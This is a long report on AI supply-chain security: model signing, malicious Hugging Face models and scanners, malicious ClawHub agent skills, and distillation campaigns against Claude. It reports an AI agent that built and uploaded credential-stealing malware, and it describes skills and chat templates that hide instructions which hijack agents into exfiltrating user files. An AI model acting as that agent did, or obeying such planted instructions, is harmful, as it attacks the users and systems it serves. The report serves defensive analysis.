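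Most of the time needed to check a signed model goes into reading its files. A processor core that handles 1.5 gigabytes a second needs 100 seconds for a 150-gigabyte model, and several cores can share the work. That is acceptable for a server that loads the model once a week. A service that starts a new copy every few minutes would probably check the model once and keep it on a read-only disk.

Nvidia has signed the models in its own catalogue since 2025, and IBM signs its Granite 4.0 models. Hugging Face lets publishers sign their changes with a personal key but doesn't require it, and its main Python library loads unsigned models without a warning. There seems to be no recent count of signed public models. Their share is probably far below PyPI's 17%, because PyPI's standard publishing workflow creates attestations automatically, while model publishers have to set up signing themselves.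 Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face could raise that share if Nvidia extends its signing practice to the hub.

Many people also use altered copies of popular models, which volunteers have compressed to run on a laptop or trained further for a special purpose. Every changed file gets a new checksum, so the original signature no longer applies. The volunteer can sign the new version, but users then have to trust the volunteer as well as the original company. A signed record of how the volunteer made the new version would help, although checking it fully would mean repeating the compression or training.

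### What provenance leaves open

A valid signature ties a file to a source, but it doesn't show that the source is harmless. Someone can register a package under a misspelled name, keep the malware in a public repository and publish it with a valid attestation. Scanners and reviewers still have to examine the code in signed packages and check signed models for harmful content.

Spam packages can have provenance too. GitHub accounts and Sigstore signing are free, so whoever uploaded the 1,500 spam projects to PyPI in 2025 could have signed them all. Requiring attestations would have added a step to the upload script, but it might have helped PyPI's staff group the projects by repository and remove them together. An attacker could avoid this by creating a new GitHub account for each package, but would then have to get past GitHub's sign-up checks as well as PyPI's.

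An attestation also covers only one file, and installing a package usually installs its dependencies too. Trail of Bits found that PyPI receives two copies of a package's dependency list, one with the upload and one inside the file, and never compares them. Installers read the copy inside the file, but some security tools read the other one and could miss a dependency that the installer fetches. PyPI has accepted this risk for now because a fix would require extensive changes to its database.

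Provenance is most useful after something has gone wrong. If a project discovers that attackers controlled its workflow for a week, the public log shows which files the workflow signed that week. Without the log, the project would have to rely on its own records, which the attackers may have altered.

### Reliance on a few build services

Some developers complain that trusted publishing makes open-source software depend on a few large companies. In March 2026 PyPI named four services that support trusted publishing: GitHub, GitLab, Google Cloud Build and ActiveState. Anyone who stole GitHub's signing key could pose as any project that publishes through GitHub. A volunteer who builds releases on a laptop can't get an attestation this way.

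The usual reply is that most of these projects already depended on their build service, which held both their source code and their PyPI token, so a break-in there would have exposed both. PyPI has also accepted trusted publishing from projects that run GitLab on their own servers since 2025, and organisations can use their own identity service. Trusted publishing remains voluntary, and developers can keep using a token instead.

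This reply is convincing as long as attestations are optional. If installers refused packages without them, a developer whose GitHub account was suspended might have no way to publish a security fix. Adding more services also creates risks, because PyPI has to make sure that none of them can vouch for another's projects. The auditors found that PyPI did not fully separate GitHub's own service from the GitHub servers that some companies run themselves. They saw no immediate danger, and PyPI has fixed the problem.

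The October attack supports a narrower version of the complaint. One GitHub account controlled LiteLLM's source code, approval rules and release workflow, so a single stolen token was enough to compromise all three. A second approval would have helped only if it had been outside GitHub, for example on PyPI. PyPI is waiting for a new upload standard that includes "Staged Previews", which would let a project upload a release and inspect it before the public can install it. If publishing the staged release had required a separate login with a hardware key, the attackers would have had to take over a PyPI account as well.

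## Malicious models on Hugging Face and the scanners that look for them

A stranger can sign a malicious model as easily as a harmless one, so someone has to look inside the files. Loading a model can run code on the user's machine, which many users don't expect because a model consists mostly of numbers.

Attackers don't need to break into Hugging Face to distribute malicious models through it. After the July 2026 intrusion, the company found no evidence of tampering with its public models, datasets or demo applications. The malicious models in the cases from later that year came from ordinary accounts.

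### Why loading a model can run code

Python programs often save data with pickle, a format that comes with the language. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved data, such as "make a table" and "put these numbers in it". Programmers can define their own data types, so pickle also has instructions that look up a function by name and call it. An ordinary model file uses them to call functions that build tables of numbers, but a malicious one can call a function that runs system commands while the file is loading, before anyone uses the model.

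Python's documentation warns against opening pickle files from untrusted sources, but researchers exchanged models this way for years because PyTorch, the most widely used library for building them, saves models in this format. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch by default calls only functions on a list of harmless ones and refuses to load files that need others. This protection is good, but it also blocks some legitimate models. A 2025 paper on PickleBall, a tool for loading pickle files more safely, found that 15% of popular models in the format would not load under such restrictions. People who need one of those models are likely to turn the restriction off.

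Model repositories can also include code openly. Hugging Face's main Python library, Transformers, supports several hundred model architectures. A team with a new architecture can put its own Python files in the repository, and a settings file points the library to them. The library runs these files only if the user has turned on the `trust_remote_code` option. They can then do anything on the machine that the user can do.

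Hugging Face can't remove this option because many legitimate models need it, at least until Transformers supports their architecture. Reading the Python files first is sound advice, but the publisher can change them the next day, so a careful user also has to pin the exact version that the program loads.

### What safetensors removes and what it leaves open

Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to replace pickle for storing a model's parameters. A safetensors file begins with a list of the tables of numbers it contains, giving each one's name, dimensions, number type and position in the file. The rest of the file contains only the numbers. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so the loader doesn't need to check whether a function is safe.

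The loader can also check the list by arithmetic. If a table has dimensions d₁ × d₂ × … × dₖ and each number takes b bytes, its start and end positions must satisfy

end − start = b × d₁ × d₂ × … × dₖ.

A table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers at two bytes each, for example, takes up 33,554,432 bytes. The tables must fill the rest of the file without gaps, so an attacker can't attach a program at the end.

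Few popular new repositories now contain pickle models. *DITTO* (2026), which also introduces a scanner, examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Only 9.3% contained any pickle models, though those 929 repositories held 9,544 in total. In 2025, *PickleBall* had put the share at 44.9% of popular models. That sample included models that had been on the hub for years, so the real decline is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Refusing all pickle files would now rule out at most a tenth of popular new repositories, and fewer if some of those also offer safetensors.

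Safetensors protects only the parameters, and a repository usually contains much more:

| Part of the repository | How it can do harm | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle file | Runs code during loading | Safetensors, or PyTorch's restricted loading |
| Python loading code | Runs if the user allows it | Reading it and fixing the version |
| Chat template | Attacks the program that applies it, or adds hidden instructions to the conversation | Applying it in a sandbox; comparing it with the original |
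| Description page | Persuades the user to run a script | Checking who published the model |
| Parameters | Make the model behave badly in certain situations | Testing the model's behaviour |

A chat template is a short text with simple commands that arrange a conversation in the format the model expects. Most users never look at it. The attack in the last row is the hardest to deal with, because a model trained to write insecure code for certain customers has a normal file.

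The loading software can also have flaws. Underhill (2026), in *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution*, reported one in June that let malicious models run code. No file format can rule out such flaws, though a simpler one gives programmers fewer chances to introduce them.

### The Hub's scanners

Hugging Face scans uploaded files. ClamAV, a free antivirus program, compares them with known malware. A pickle scanner reads the instructions in each pickle file without running them and lists the functions the file would call. The hub also shows results from two security companies, Protect AI and JFrog, and from VirusTotal, a service that looks up a file's checksum in a large malware database. This lookup finds only files that somebody has already reported.

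On the website, a visitor sees the scan result next to each file, with a warning if a scanner considers the file unsafe. For a pickle file, the visitor can also open the list of functions, which is useful to someone who knows what they do but probably confusing to everyone else. A warning doesn't normally prevent the download. A developer who loads the model by name in Python never sees the page, and PyPI's new security tab has the same problem.

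If a scanner flags only functions known to be dangerous, attackers will look for one that isn't on the list. Flagging everything except functions known to be harmless would catch many legitimate models that use unusual functions. Some functions are harmless or dangerous depending on what the file passes to them, so JFrog's scanner analyses what the code would do. While advertising the scanner in 2025, JFrog said this removed more than 96% of the false alarms that other scanners raised on the hub.

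### What the scans have found

By April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million versions of models in 1.41 million repositories and had found 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, or about one model in 27 if each repository holds one model. This is not the share of models that contain malware, because an unusual function in a researcher's old pickle file can count as suspicious even if nobody intended harm.

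*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a November 2026 scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories. The scan counted only models that were actually malicious and found five, with 2,428 downloads in total. All five were in GGUF, a format for running models on personal computers that stores the parameters, settings and chat template in one file. The report's methods concern this format, so the count is best read as covering certain attacks on GGUF users, not all malicious models on the hub.

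The "victims" in the title are also a count of downloads. Many people who downloaded the files may never have run the hidden program, and some downloads may have come from scanners or repeated requests. But an average of 486 downloads per model is more than most models on the hub ever get.

Malware is so rare on Hugging Face that, as on PyPI, even an accurate scanner would raise mostly false alarms. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the hub had 226,310 GGUF repositories, so a scanner that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would have raised about 226 false alarms along with the five real ones. The repositories held 2.56 petabytes of parameters, or about 11 gigabytes each on average, so reading every byte would make a scanner slow and expensive.

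The larger of the two campaigns Düzgün found shows why one scan at upload is not enough. An account called Mir2k published two models on November 22 and 24 with a Windows remote-control program stored after the parameters. Programs that run GGUF models don't use that part of the file, so the malware did nothing by itself. The attacker later changed the chat template so that the model's answers included a command to unpack the malware. A scanner that had checked only the first version's template would have found nothing wrong. The other campaign used templates to hijack coding agents, which could carry out a planted instruction without a person reading it first.

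Hugging Face disabled all five models, but Faisal reported that a copy of one was still available on Ollama, another service that distributes models for personal computers. To catch such copies, hubs would need to share the checksums of files they remove, and a copy with even one changed byte would still not match.

Laboratory tests give a better idea of how often scanners miss malware, because the researchers know which files are malicious. *DITTO* assembled 959 harmless pickle models and 92 malicious ones to test its scanner, which processed every file and caught all 92 in each of three runs. But the 92 include a type of attack that the researchers had discovered themselves and built the scanner to recognise, so the result is weaker evidence about attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

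That attack is one of a broad class of evasions that refer to a dangerous function indirectly, so a scanner looking for the function's name misses it. Other evasions exploit differences between the scanner and the real loader. For example, a damaged file may make the scanner fail but still open in the loader. Scanner makers fix these gaps as researchers report them. PyTorch's restricted loading is a stronger defence against such evasions because it checks a function when loading the file would use it, however the file refers to it.

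### The fake OpenAI repository

Users of the most prominent malicious repository of 2026 ran the malware themselves, so its creator didn't need to evade a pickle scanner. In April, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. Someone copied its description almost word for word into a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which the AI security company HiddenLayer found on May 7. The copy differed mainly in its instructions, which told users to download the repository and run a script, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026).

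The script imitated a real model loader and produced fake training output while it fetched a command from a public text-sharing site. On Windows, this led to a program that stole saved passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and other secrets. On Macs and Linux machines, the attack failed silently. The attackers could replace the command at any time without touching the repository. A scanner that examined only the repository would have found a short script that downloads something, as many legitimate scripts do.

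The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". The names of the accounts that liked the repository are very strong evidence that the likes were inflated. Of the 667 accounts, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and three digits, 153 had names made of an adjective, a noun and four digits, and only ten had other kinds of names.

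HiddenLayer published no such breakdown for the downloads, but downloads would have been easy to fake. If each request counts as a download, a single anonymous address could produce 244,000 in less than seven hours without exceeding the hub's rate limit. Some of the downloads were probably real, since a repository at the top of the list attracts visitors, but there is no good estimate of how many.

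Even a real download would not by itself mean an infection, because the user still had to run the script on a Windows machine. Some reports missed this, including CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026), which attributes to HiddenLayer an estimate that 244,000 users "downloaded and executed" the malware. HiddenLayer's report contains no such estimate, and the true number of victims is probably far smaller.

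The likes would also have been cheap to fake. At the average American price for getting past a text-message check, 667 accounts would cost about $173, and accounts that need only an email address are presumably cheaper. A day's popularity is therefore almost no evidence that a repository is safe. A long record is somewhat better evidence, because when thousands of developers have used a model for a year, many people have had a chance to notice a problem. However, an attacker who steals the publisher's token inherits that record.

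A user could have avoided the fake by following the link from OpenAI's own website. Hugging Face could ignore likes from very new accounts, or make new repositories wait a few days before they can trend. A wait would hurt honest publishers, because people want a trending list to show what came out this week. It might be reasonable to exempt organisations whose identity Hugging Face has verified.

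HiddenLayer also found six earlier repositories whose scripts fetched their commands from the same address as the fake OpenAI repository. An account called anthfu had uploaded them on April 24, and some of the suspicious accounts that liked the fake OpenAI repository also followed anthfu. If staff had identified one of the six as malicious, they could have searched for that address and found the fake OpenAI repository as soon as it appeared. This approach is similar to grouping Sybil accounts by their behaviour, and it stops working once attackers use a new address each time.

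Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, a Russian news report from October, describes mass impersonation on Hugging Face. People who wanted to run Alibaba's Qwen2 model ended up mining cryptocurrency, and one of the most popular fakes contained no neural network. In December, The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) reported 3,501 demo applications on Hugging Face and 1,559 repositories on GitHub that advertised fake game cheats. One of the installers contained a program that steals data from Windows machines. A model scanner is of little use against these pages because the bait is an advertisement, not a model. Limiting new accounts and searching for near-identical pages would probably help more.

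### The agent that stole its own keys

On November 24, 2026, a new Hugging Face account published files that it presented as a modified version of Meta's small Llama 3.2 model. The files contained a program for stealing credentials. The security company JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the fake (ThreatRoundup, *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys*, 2026).

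JFrog could tell because the malware ran on the machine the agent had used to make it, fourteen seconds after the upload. It collected that machine's secrets and sent them to a Hugging Face repository, as it would have done with a victim's. The stolen data included an OpenAI API key, a database password and a list of the agent's tasks. It also showed that the agent was running a phishing server and a pool of home internet connections for relaying its traffic.

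The agent was working inside ARTEX, a framework for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Criminals and state hackers also use it. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) lists six such groups, including Salt Typhoon from China and Onyx Sleet from North Korea. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) counted 2,557 systems that had hosted the framework, 1,608 of which were live and open to the public at the time.

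The fake Llama model attacked through the repository's Python loading code, two malicious pickle files and the chat template. None of these routes would have worked on an up-to-date machine with default settings, because PyTorch blocks the pickle files, Transformers applies the template in a sandbox, and the loading code needs the user's permission to run. The attack depended on people who use older software, apply templates without a sandbox or routinely switch on `trust_remote_code`.

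The same account then uploaded nine malformed repositories to test how a loader handles tokenizer files. Five hours after the first upload, the account, by then renamed, published a second fake, which posed as a version of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model. This one had no parameters, and the hub showed no warning about it. It contained no pickle file for a pickle scanner to examine, and its loading code was ordinary Python, which can be hard to tell from the code in a legitimate repository. The code looked for storage folders and database settings that seem to belong to one platform for running models.

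A rule that flags any repository with loading code but no parameters would have caught the second fake, and it would need very little computing time. It would also flag legitimate repositories that contain only code, and an attacker could get around it by adding a file of random numbers. It still seems worth using to select repositories for a person to review.

Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day: the two fake models, the nine tests and two for storing stolen data. The storage repositories were empty, and JFrog found no real victim. The quick response was part of the reason, but few people would have found the malware in the few hours it was public under an unknown account's name.

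### What the agent did and what a person did

JFrog has not identified the person behind the agent. Someone had to install ARTEX, give it a goal and connect it to a model, in this case OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which the operator accessed through a reseller. Check Point found that ARTEX users typically set an initial objective and leave the agents to pursue it, often with very little further involvement.

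The malicious models were built, uploaded and tested within an ARTEX task. It is less clear who chose Hugging Face as the target, or who decided to aim the second model at one platform. The stolen data show where the code ran, but an operator who typed a new instruction between the two uploads could have left much the same traces. The evidence strongly supports the claim that an AI agent built and published the models, but not that it decided by itself to attack Hugging Face's users.

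The change between the two models may mean that the agent learned from what happened to the first, but it could also have been following a plan from the start. Five hours is not especially fast, since a skilled person could have done the same work in an afternoon. A careful person would probably have avoided the self-theft by testing the malware on an empty machine.

Without the leak, JFrog would have had only malicious files that a person could just as well have written, and the question of who made them might have stayed open for months, as it did at RubyGems.

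### Stolen data on the hub

The agent used Hugging Face both to spread the malware and to store the data it stole. This helps an attacker because a company that runs models has to let its servers connect to the hub, and a firewall that checks only the destination will let the stolen data through.

Satou (2026), in *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend*, describes a malicious npm package from April whose operator distributed malware through Hugging Face and later stored stolen data in private datasets there. HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) examines files left in public repositories in July by the agent that broke into Hugging Face. Model scanners don't help with a private dataset full of passwords, because it may contain no executable code.

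Companies can deal with most of this themselves. A server that only runs models needs to download from the hub but has no reason to upload, so ThreatRoundup recommends blocking uploads to Hugging Face at the company's proxy, the machine that relays its internet traffic. The proxy has to inspect encrypted connections to distinguish uploads from downloads, which takes some setup. Blocking uploads would have stopped the November malware from sending anything to the hub, even if someone had loaded the model with every protection switched off. An attacker could send the data somewhere else instead, so the company should also block the server from reaching any address it doesn't need.

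## Malicious skills on ClawHub, a registry for AI agents

Model scanners mostly look for code, but instructions in ordinary English can also make an AI agent harm its user. Agents read such instructions in skills, which strangers publish in public registries much like packages. In early 2026, attackers uploaded hundreds of malicious skills to ClawHub, the registry for an agent called OpenClaw, most of them from two accounts.

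### What a skill is

A skill is a folder that an agent uses to do a particular task, such as editing a presentation or summarising a video. Its main file, SKILL.md, contains a name, a short description and instructions in plain language. The folder can also include scripts and reference documents. If the description seems relevant to the user's request, the agent loads the instructions and follows them. This may involve running one of the skill's scripts or some other command, typically with the user's own permissions.

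OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people connect to their email, calendars and chat accounts. It became very popular in early 2026, and ClawHub grew with it. The registry had 2,857 skills in early February, and *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) counted 65,175 in late June.

In early February, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill on ClawHub. The account's age was the only restriction, according to *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports that ClawHub had no automated scanning and no signatures. Researchers at OpenSourceMalware, who usually search npm and PyPI, found their first malicious skill within minutes. Many of the malicious skills had the harmful instructions in the first paragraph of SKILL.md.

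### The ClawHavoc campaign

The first malicious skill appeared on January 27. On January 31, seven accounts published 386 more, 354 of them from the account hightower6eu. The security company Koi then audited the whole registry and found that 341 skills, or 12%, were malicious. Koi (2026) attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

The skills posed as useful tools. Koi counted 111 for cryptocurrency users, 57 for YouTube and 29 with names that resembled ClawHub's own. Their documentation looked professional and could run to 500–700 lines, but its prerequisites included installing a helper program from another website. The program was malware that stole passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and other secrets.

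This trick didn't need a software flaw. Antiy suggests it worked because people who use AI tools are accustomed to installing extra components, so one more didn't seem odd.

### Why the counts differ

Published counts of malicious skills range from 341 to 1,184. Antiy's count is the highest and covers everything uploaded by February 5. The security company Acronis later found 575 from 13 accounts, according to Cyber Security News' *Hackers Leveraged Hugging Face and ClawHub With 575+ Malicious Skills*. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2026) confirmed 627 in a snapshot of the registry from April 20.

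| Count by | Malicious skills | From hightower6eu | From sakaen736jih | Share from these two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antiy | 1,184 | 677 | 390 | 90% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 627 | 354 | 198 | 88% |
| Acronis | 575 | 334 | 199 | 93% |

The same two accounts lead all three lists, so Acronis and the ClawHavoc researchers mostly counted the same skills, and adding their totals together would count many skills twice. Antiy's figures for the two accounts are about double the others. It counted packages in ClawHub's upload history, where one skill can probably appear several times, for example in different versions.

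Koi's count of malicious skills rose to 824 by February 16, when the registry had more than 10,700 skills. The 824 include about 25 new types, so the count covers more than the original campaign. The best estimate for the first months of 2026 seems to be between 600 and 800 separate malicious listings.

### What an upload cap would have stopped

A limit on uploads per account would have blocked most of the skills published in ClawHavoc on January 31, because one account, hightower6eu, published 354 of the 386. If ClawHub had allowed each account 10 new skills a day, like PyPI's limit for organisations, hightower6eu could have published only 10. The other six accounts published 32 between them, so the day's total would have been at most 42.

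Such a cap would have inconvenienced few honest publishers. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) counted 48,682 skills from 17,130 authors in March, an average of fewer than three per author.

But the attackers wouldn't have needed many more accounts to get around the cap. The 13 accounts that Acronis found could have published 130 skills a day under it, and all 575 in five days. Publishing 354 skills in a single day would take 36 accounts. ClawHub's age rule would delay the attacker by only a week, because all 36 accounts could age at the same time. A cap would therefore have given ClawHub's staff a few days to notice the campaign, if they were looking for one.

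The attackers also uploaded the same material repeatedly. Koi's list includes dozens of skills whose names differ only in a random ending, and *Technical Report* (2026), on threats from agent skills, describes attackers republishing a skill under new names and authors. When Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) removed exact duplicates from a collection of 703 malicious skills in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, 193 remained.

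A registry that compared the contents of new uploads could have caught many of these copies, however many accounts the attacker used. It would have to look for near-copies as well as exact ones. This would also flag people's own adaptations of someone else's skill, so staff would have to review those uploads.

Even a small number of skills can reach many people. When Antiy published its report, 60 malicious skills from a third account were still online. They had been downloaded 14,285 times, an average of about 238 each, but nobody knows how many of those downloads led to an infection.

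### Harmful instructions in plain text

A scanner that examines only code would have found little wrong with most ClawHavoc skills, because the malware was on another website and the skill contained only text that persuaded someone to download it. The attackers could also put the malware in a password-protected archive, which an automatic scanner can't open, and give the user the password in the instructions.

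A malicious skill's text can target the agent instead of the user. SecurityWeek reported that Acronis found hidden instructions that an agent may carry out without its user noticing. An agent is in some ways an easier target than a person because it is designed to follow written instructions.

Zhao and colleagues give an example in which neither the text nor the code looks especially suspicious. The skill is for editing presentations, and its last instruction is to run a "backup" script that sends the user's presentation to a stranger's server. Backups are normal, and so are scripts that upload a file, so a scanner has to connect the instruction with the script to detect the theft.

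The harmful part of a malicious skill usually seems to be in plain text. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identified 632 harmful elements in 157 malicious skills, with 84.2% in SKILL.md and only 8.5% in executable code.

Language models are much better than fixed rules at recognising such text. Yang and colleagues tested Cisco's skill-scanner on 93 malicious skills written mainly in natural language. It caught 7.5% of them with rules alone and 96.8% with a language model added. Adding the same model to SkillSpector, a similar tool from Nvidia, raised its detection rate from 11.8% to 64.5%.

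The improvement comes with false alarms, because malicious and legitimate skills often ask for the same access. An agent needs access to an email account to send email, for example. One detector blocked a phone-call skill for sending an API key to the service that had issued the key, which is how the skill logs in. Across the detectors, more than a third of the findings behind false alarms concerned access to credentials, settings or other local data.

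### Scans of whole registries

In January 2026, Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from two other registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. They used fixed rules and a language model to flag 4,287 as suspicious, then ran each one in an isolated container with fake passwords and keys to see whether it tried to send them anywhere or did anything else it shouldn't. Of the 762 that behaved suspiciously, two reviewers confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the original sample. A single attacker had made 54.1% of the malicious skills.

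This method produces few false accusations but misses skills that wait before they act, because each test lasted at most 60 seconds. The researchers rechecked 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed and found that 1.9% were attacks. If that rate holds for all 4,130, they missed about 78. Another 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that had not gone off during the test, so the real number could be considerably higher.

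Zhao and colleagues' system for ClawHub uses a language model to translate each instruction in a skill into a simple statement, such as "read this file" or "send this to that address". It combines these statements with the skill's scripts and traces where the data goes. If a private file ends up at an outside address, fixed rules flag the skill. The system flagged 2,473 of 66,157 skills, and the researchers confirmed 627 of those after test runs and manual review.

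Three out of four alarms were therefore false or impossible to confirm, but a registry of this size can still manage the work of checking them. In a laboratory test with equal numbers of malicious and harmless skills, the system caught 95% of the malicious ones but wrongly flagged 24% of the harmless ones. It flagged less than 4% of everything on ClawHub, so the harmless skills in the test were presumably harder to judge than most real ones.

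Other scans of ClawHub give very different rates. *ClawdPwned* found 49 likely malicious skills among 2,556, or 1.9%, while Koi found 12% in a registry of nearly the same size. The *ClawdPwned* rate may be lower because its sample dates from before the flood of January 31 or after the first removals. *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (2026) reports that ClawHub's own signals labelled more than 30% of skills as suspicious or malicious. Most of these were labelled only suspicious, which can mean no more than broad permissions or poor documentation, so the 30% is not a malware rate.

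### ClawHub's later controls

ClawHub's first response was a report button. According to Antiy, each user could have up to 20 active reports, and the site automatically hid any skill that three different users had reported. Hiding all 354 skills from hightower6eu would have taken 1,062 reports from at least 54 users. Someone with three accounts could also have hidden 20 of a competitor's skills, because the rule, unlike the one PyPI had proposed, didn't require a report from a trusted researcher.

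ClawHub also began sending skills to VirusTotal, which Hugging Face uses too. VirusTotal looks up checksums, has a language model analyse what the code does, and rescans the skills every day, since antivirus companies may not recognise a file as malicious until some time after its upload.

By the end of May, ClawHub was checking skills before publication. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) describe the process in *ClawHub Security Signals*. They work for the OpenClaw Foundation and Nvidia, so this is the operators' own account. ClawHub examined each skill with VirusTotal, SkillSpector and a set of fixed rules. ClawScan then used a language model to weigh the results together with information about the skill's origin, and rated the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. ClawHub blocked downloads of skills rated malicious, but signing was still only a proposal.

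Of 67,453 skills on May 31, ClawScan rated 206 as malicious and 25,504 as suspicious. The scanners behind these ratings rarely flag the same skills. Of the skills flagged by at least one scanner, 81.9% were flagged by only one. SkillSpector flagged nearly half of the registry but only 14 of the 206 malicious skills, while VirusTotal flagged 150. VirusTotal is good at recognising known malware in files, and SkillSpector looks for instructions that give an agent too much power. ClawScan identified another 50 malicious skills from their origin and other records, although no scanner had flagged them.

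Koc and colleagues argue that this disagreement is a reason to use several scanners, which seems right. But the disagreement doesn't show how often the combination is correct, because the final ratings are also automatic. Xiong and Zhang had two reviewers judge 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The scanner that uses a language model had flagged about 61% of the skills the reviewers considered worth flagging, VirusTotal 25% and the fixed rules 22%. The reviewers would also have flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. They counted issues other than malware, such as privacy problems, so these figures probably understate how well the scanners detect actual attacks.

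Yang and colleagues tested ClawHub's fixed rules on 886 malicious skills and 591 harmless ones. The rules blocked only 7.4% of the malicious skills, but none of the harmless ones. Rules this cautious are reasonable for automatic blocking, as long as another check screens for the other 92.6%.

The best detector in the study, a community tool called skill-vetter, caught 93.0% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones when it ran on Qwen3.6, a model with downloadable weights. Checking all of ClawHub this way would cost around $78, or about a tenth of a cent per skill. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the same check would cost about $34,000 and wrongly flag 31% of harmless skills. Even with Qwen3.6, skill-vetter would raise about 4,200 false alarms across the registry, far more than the 206 skills that ClawScan rated malicious.

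There is some evidence that the situation on ClawHub improved. When Zhao and colleagues checked again on July 15, the registry's records still listed only 23 of the 627 malicious skills they had found, all with a warning label. ClawHub had removed everything from the two largest accounts. Three accounts, all on Antiy's list by early February, had published 572 of the 627. Although the registry grew enormously over the next two months, the scan found only 55 malicious skills from anyone else, so there probably wasn't a second campaign of the same size in that time.

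The controls may be part of the reason, but the attackers could also have lost interest or learned to write skills that the scan didn't recognise. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, looked for malicious skills that ClawHub had failed to block between February and May, and found five. OpenClaw banned the publishers' accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

Attackers can also publish elsewhere. According to Yang and colleagues, skillsmp.com lists more than four million skill files and runs no scanner, and neither does skills.rest. Both sites mainly index skills from public GitHub repositories, so an attacker banned from ClawHub can put the same skill on GitHub and wait for the sites to list it.

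## Fraudulent accounts at an API provider: the distillation campaigns against Claude

The companies that set out to copy Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wanted millions of its answers as training data for their own models. A provider would soon notice one customer asking for that many, so the companies used thousands of accounts, far more than the two that published most of the malicious skills on ClawHub.

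### The February 2026 report

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI labs had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is one request and its answer. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000.

The labs mainly targeted Claude's strongest capabilities, such as writing code and using tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, which gave DeepSeek a scoring system for training its own model. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

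Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with high confidence, using IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. In the Moonshot campaign, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The report contains no logs, so outsiders have to take the attribution largely on trust, although the evidence it describes sounds strong.

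### Resellers

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Resellers, also known as "transfer stations", sell access to these customers anyway. A customer sends a request to the reseller, whose software forwards it to Claude through one of many accounts and passes the answer back. When Anthropic bans an account, the reseller replaces it. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers, so a single account could send both a lab's harvesting requests and someone else's ordinary coding questions.

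Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes how resellers open these accounts with false identities and fake or stolen cards. Some resellers also save their customers' exchanges with Claude and sell them. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, trained on transcripts it had bought from such resellers. MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own reseller, which offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic infers that MiniMax did this to collect customers' exchanges with the models.

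Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and kept exchanges for training. They presented Claude's answers as those of their own models, so the customers thought they were using a Chinese model.

### How little each account has to do

In the February campaigns, the average account made

16,000,000 / 24,000 ≈ 667

exchanges in total. That is not much for a developer. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026), which simulates abuse of AI services, assumes that a heavy but honest user has about five sessions a day with 25 requests each. Such a user would reach 667 in less than six days. The simulated distillation account makes about 132 requests a day, compared with the honest user's 125, so a usage limit strict enough to stop one would stop the other.

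The average also hides large differences. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, which means several thousand or more per account. The September report gives enough detail to work out daily rates for some later campaigns:

| Campaign | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | 1 day | nearly 3 million | more than 3,500 | about 860 |
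| Zhipu | 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | about 280 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | more than 400,000 | more than 1,500 | about 13 |
| Moonshot, forwarded customers | 10 days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 6 |

The Zhipu rate is probably too low, because it covers only one of the company's uses of Claude. Alibaba's accounts averaged one request every 100 seconds, day and night. A per-account limit could have slowed them, but no limit that honest customers would accept could have stopped Moonshot's accounts.

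### Linking the accounts

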